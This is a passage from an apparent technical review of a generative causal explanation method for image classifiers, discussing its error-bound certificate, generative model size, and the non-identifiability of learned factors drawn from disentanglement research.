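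The tests also use different pictures. The flow is measured on pictures generated from random draws of all the factors, while the accuracy is measured on pictures of real clothes with one factor replaced. A factor could matter mainly for combinations of factors that are common under the prior but rare in the real pictures.

Both rankings are valid. Accuracy is the better measure for a developer who wants to know what could make the classifier mislabel a coat. If someone uses the classifier's probabilities, for example to decide which cases a person should check, information flow is more useful.

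### What the 5% error bound certifies

Guessing the clothing classifier's output from α gives an error rate of at most 5%, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use this bound to certify that the generative model is large enough. When C is 1.03 nats, at most 0.10 bits of uncertainty about the output remain once α is known, and the bound is half of that. The factor is one half because no distribution has a higher ratio of error rate to entropy than a fair toss between two classes, which has an error rate of one half and an entropy of 1 bit.

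The certificate implies, though O'Shaughnessy and colleagues do not say so, that once α is known, β can provide at most the remaining 0.10 bits of information about the output. Because α and β are independent, β's own information flow is also at most 0.10 bits. This partly answers Reviewer 1's objection that nothing guarantees β has zero effect when the data are not Gaussian. There is no guarantee before training, but a high C afterwards shows that all the noncausal factors together have little influence on average.

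A factor can strongly influence a minority of cases even when the average is only 0.10 bits. Suppose α determines the output for nine in ten generated pictures, and β determines which of two equally likely classes is chosen for the rest. The remaining uncertainty is then exactly 0.10 bits and the error is 5%, but a user who looked only at α would have no explanation for one picture in ten.

The certificate also doesn't measure whether the pictures are realistic or varied. A generative map might be able to produce only three pictures (one T-shirt, one dress and one coat) and use α to choose among them. If the classifier were sure about all three, the map would have the highest possible C and an error bound of zero, but it would show almost nothing about how the classifier treats other clothes.

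Conversely, a good explanation can fail to qualify for the certificate if the classifier is unsure. For example, suppose a two-class classifier always gives one class a probability of 0.9, and α determines which class. The remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits, so the bound on the error is 23%. The actual error in predicting the random draw Y is 10%, and a user predicting only the more probable class would always be right.

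The bound also does not apply to a person's predictions. It assumes that the predictor knows the exact value of α and the exact corresponding probabilities, whereas a user sees only a few rows of pictures.

### Generative models of different sizes

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tested how large the generative model has to be by varying the number of filters in each convolutional layer of the encoder and decoder from 8 to 64. A filter responds to one small visual pattern or, in the decoder, draws one. The models ranged from about 12,000 to about 324,000 parameters, and they trained each size with several values of λ.

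The models with few filters could not reach satisfactory values of C and D at the same time. The small model mentioned earlier, whose pictures only weakly resembled the training data, had eight filters. A model with 64 filters and the same λ, about 0.013, separated the factors well and produced pictures that looked like real clothes.

This result shows why a user cannot judge from C alone whether a model is large enough. A small model can use its limited capacity to influence the classifier rather than to represent the pictures, as the map with only three pictures does. The user also has to check D and look at the samples.

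Reviewer 4 worried that explaining a large classifier might require a generative network of similar size. In these experiments, even the largest generative model was only about a quarter the size of the clothing classifier, which has about 1.2 million parameters, calculated from the layer sizes in the paper. The necessary size probably depends more on the pictures than on the classifier. For example, a program that only measures whether a photograph is mostly red or mostly blue needs very few parameters, but explaining it by this method would still require a model that can generate realistic photographs.

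O'Shaughnessy and colleagues write that the only drawback of a model with too much capacity is that it takes more computation to train. But a more flexible generative map can arrange the same pictures among its factors in more ways, so it may be less clear which arrangement training will produce.

### Why pictures alone do not determine the factors

If retraining the explanation from different random starting weights produces different factors but an equally high objective value, the user has no reason to prefer either set. Researchers call a model identifiable if the data and the objective determine its factors uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as reversing the sign of a factor.

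Research on this question mostly concerns disentanglement, which means learning a representation in which each underlying factor of the data, such as the colour of an object, corresponds to a single learned factor. Reviewer 2 pointed out that a generative model with disentangled factors and good samples could do the same job as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' method. A user could train it on the pictures alone and then test which factors affect the classifier. Reviewer 1 asked for a discussion of a paper that casts doubt on the first step. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that disentangling factors from unlabelled data requires further assumptions about both the model and the data.

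They prove that for any set of two or more independent latent factors, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the joint distribution of the factors unchanged but make every new factor depend on every old one. A decoder that first undoes such a transformation produces the same pictures from the new factors as the original decoder does from the old ones. The pictures alone therefore don't determine which set generated them, so if an algorithm that uses only pictures produces a result that is disentangled with respect to one set, that result is entangled with respect to the other.

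For Gaussian factors, a rotation is enough, as the income and savings factors showed. Locatello and colleagues emphasise that the theorem also covers distributions that change when rotated, such as uniform ones. For example, if we convert two independent factors, each uniform between 0 and 1, to standard Gaussians, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert both back, the new factors are also independent and uniform. But raising only the first original factor from 0.50 to 0.84, with the second at 0.50, raises both new factors from 0.50 to 0.76.

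### Twelve thousand trained models

The theorem concerns all possible models, so methods that work on real pictures might still exist. Locatello and colleagues tested six VAE variants designed to encourage disentanglement, using seven datasets whose true factors were known. They trained each variant on each dataset with six settings for how strongly it encouraged disentanglement, and repeated every combination with 50 random seeds, which determine the starting weights and other random choices. They scored the resulting models, more than 12,000 in total, with six measures of disentanglement.

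The random seed accounted for 41% of the differences in scores on average. The choice of variant explained 37%, and variant and setting together explained the remaining 59%. A lucky run with a bad setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one.

Users could accept this if they could recognise a good run. Locatello and colleagues tried to identify good runs without labels, using quantities such as the reconstruction error and the value of the training objective, but found no reliable pattern. They also took the best setting from one dataset and tested it on another against a randomly selected model. When they used the same measure of disentanglement for both datasets, the transferred setting did at least as well in 59.3% of cases, only slightly better than chance. When they changed the measure too, the figure fell to 54.9%.

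*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that measures of disentanglement do not always agree on what counts as disentangled and that they differ systematically. A user who wanted to select the best of several runs would therefore need both labels and a reason to trust one measure over another.

One of the results is relevant to O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' hope that a prior which encourages independence more strongly would make their causal graph more valid. Most of the variants reduced the correlations among latent values sampled from the encoder's distributions. But as the pressure towards independence increased, the means of these distributions generally became more correlated. The only exception was a variant that penalises correlations among the means directly. Anyone who encodes real pictures and uses the means as latent values should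 therefore measure the correlations instead of relying on the training method to remove them.

### When additional information helps

Some restrictions do make hidden factors recoverable. Locatello and colleagues mention the classical result for linear maps with independent, non-Gaussian sources. The earlier test case, with data spread over a square, is an example. Similar results are generally not available for nonlinear maps. Locatello and colleagues see more promise in using additional information, such as the order of frames in a video, knowledge of which pictures share a factor, or the chance to interact with the scene.

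O'Shaughnessy and colleagues describe their method as a form of disentanglement supervised by the classifier's probabilities. They expect training to separate the aspects that affect the classifier's output from those that do not, which is a more modest aim than the usual one of matching each factor to one meaningful feature. The impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to algorithms that use only pictures, and this method also uses information from the classifier.

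Reviewer 4 suggested that an existing method, the multi-level VAE, could use the classifier in a cruder way. This method learns from groups of pictures and separates what the members of a group share from what varies among them. A user could group the pictures by their predicted class. This would treat a picture with a 97% probability of "dress" the same as one with a 60% probability, whereas C depends on the probabilities themselves.

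C also helps a user choose among runs without labels, because a run that mixes colour and outline scores worse on the colour classifier than one that assigns colour to α. This is an advantage over the methods Locatello and colleagues studied. But C measures only α's effect on the classifier, not all of its effects on the picture.

### Two maps that the objective cannot distinguish

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares, and a classifier responds only to colour. The table shows two generative maps for this collection, with each factor either low or high.

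| Factor values | Straight map | Crossed map |
|---|---|---|
| α low, β low | Red circle | Red circle |
| α low, β high | Red square | Red square |
| α high, β low | Blue circle | Blue square |
| α high, β high | Blue square | Blue circle |

Both maps produce the four kinds of picture equally often, so their distributions match the data equally well. In both, α determines the colour and C is 1 bit. The flow from β to the output is zero in both, whether or not an intervention also fixes α. No measure computed only from the factors and the output can distinguish the maps.

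However, the two maps would give a user different explanations. When α changes and β stays low, the straight map turns a red circle into a blue circle, while the crossed map turns it into a blue square. With the crossed map, the user could easily conclude that the classifier's output depends on outline. Setting α changes the output under both maps, but the objective does not determine what else changes along with the colour.

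The same freedom exists for continuous factors. Let R(α) be a rotation of the noncausal factors by an amount that depends on α, and define a new map

g′(α, β) = g(α, R(α)β).

Since β has a standard Gaussian distribution, rotating it doesn't change the distribution of pictures for any fixed α. The new map therefore has the same C, and the same D if D depends only on the generated pictures. But varying α with β fixed now also changes the style of the pictures. For the threes and eights, closing the loops could also make the digit thicker or more slanted. This can happen even with only one causal factor, where only the sign of α was undetermined for linear maps.

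In the published sweeps, the loops close while the thickness and slant stay the same, and the group in Amsterdam reproduced the main image results. The objective alone does not explain this. A likely reason is that training a small network tends to produce simple maps, in which style works the same way for threes and eights. The VAE's version of D may also help, because it depends on how easily the encoder can infer the factors. These are the kind of assumptions about the model and data that Locatello and colleagues want researchers to state openly.

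The sweeps of β can correct a misleading sweep of α. In the crossed map, changing β while α stays low turns a red circle into a red square, and the output remains "red". A user who also looks at this row can tell that outline has no effect, so the change of colour must have caused the change of output in the α sweep. This is easy with one noncausal factor, but with seven there may be no single row that isolates the change of style that accompanies α.

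With two or more causal factors, training also doesn't determine how they are rotated among themselves, because such a rotation changes neither C nor the distribution of pictures. It does change each factor's separate information flow, as it did for the bank's income and savings factors. Reviewer 2's question about α₁ and α₂ is therefore about a ranking that might differ in another training run, even if the joint flow stayed the same.

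A user can test how much this matters by training the explanation with several random seeds, moving α from the same starting pictures in each run until the label changes, and comparing the resulting pictures. Comparing the encoded values of α between runs would not be enough, since the straight and crossed maps assign the same α to every picture. If the digits become slanted in one run and not in another, the classifier does not require slant. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues do not report how much their factors vary from seed to seed.

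### Larger images, known answers and users

The published experiments involve at most three classes and two causal factors. Reviewer 3 doubted that the method would scale to many factors and pointed out that the distribution of inputs in real problems is often hard to approximate. Reviewer 4 gave the example of ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes in its standard version. A colour photograph at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels contains 192 times as many numbers as an MNIST digit. Generating realistic photographs is less of an obstacle now, because image generators have improved a great deal since 2020. But the generator also needs a small set of independent factors that training can adapt to the classifier.

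The number of samples would also have to grow. An estimate of C from 100 draws of α cannot exceed log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, because 100 draws can distinguish at most 100 cases. With 1,000 equally common classes, C can be as high as about 10 bits. An estimate from 100 draws would therefore leave at least 3.3 bits unexplained, and the certified error bound would exceed 100%. Certifying an error of at most 5% would take at least 930 draws of α, even if hardly any two of them produced the same class. With 25 draws of β for each, one estimate would require more than 23,000 generated photographs.

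O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did not test their explanations on users. They warn that explanation methods can leave people with a deceptively incomplete understanding of a system or falsely assure them that it is fair. They add that this criticism may apply especially to their own method, because it explains one neural network with another that is also difficult to understand. With the crossed map, for example, an explanation could mislead people in these ways even if the calculations were correct.

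They checked their method against known answers only for the points in a plane, not for images. The datasets that Locatello and colleagues used would allow such a check on images, since the true factors behind each picture are known. A researcher could train a classifier on pictures where colour and shape usually go together, recolour the pictures to find out which of the two it relies on, and then see whether α reproduces that aspect but not the other. The most informative test would use a classifier that relies on the wrong aspect, because a model that had learned what distinguishes the true classes would then give a different answer from one that had learned what the classifier uses.
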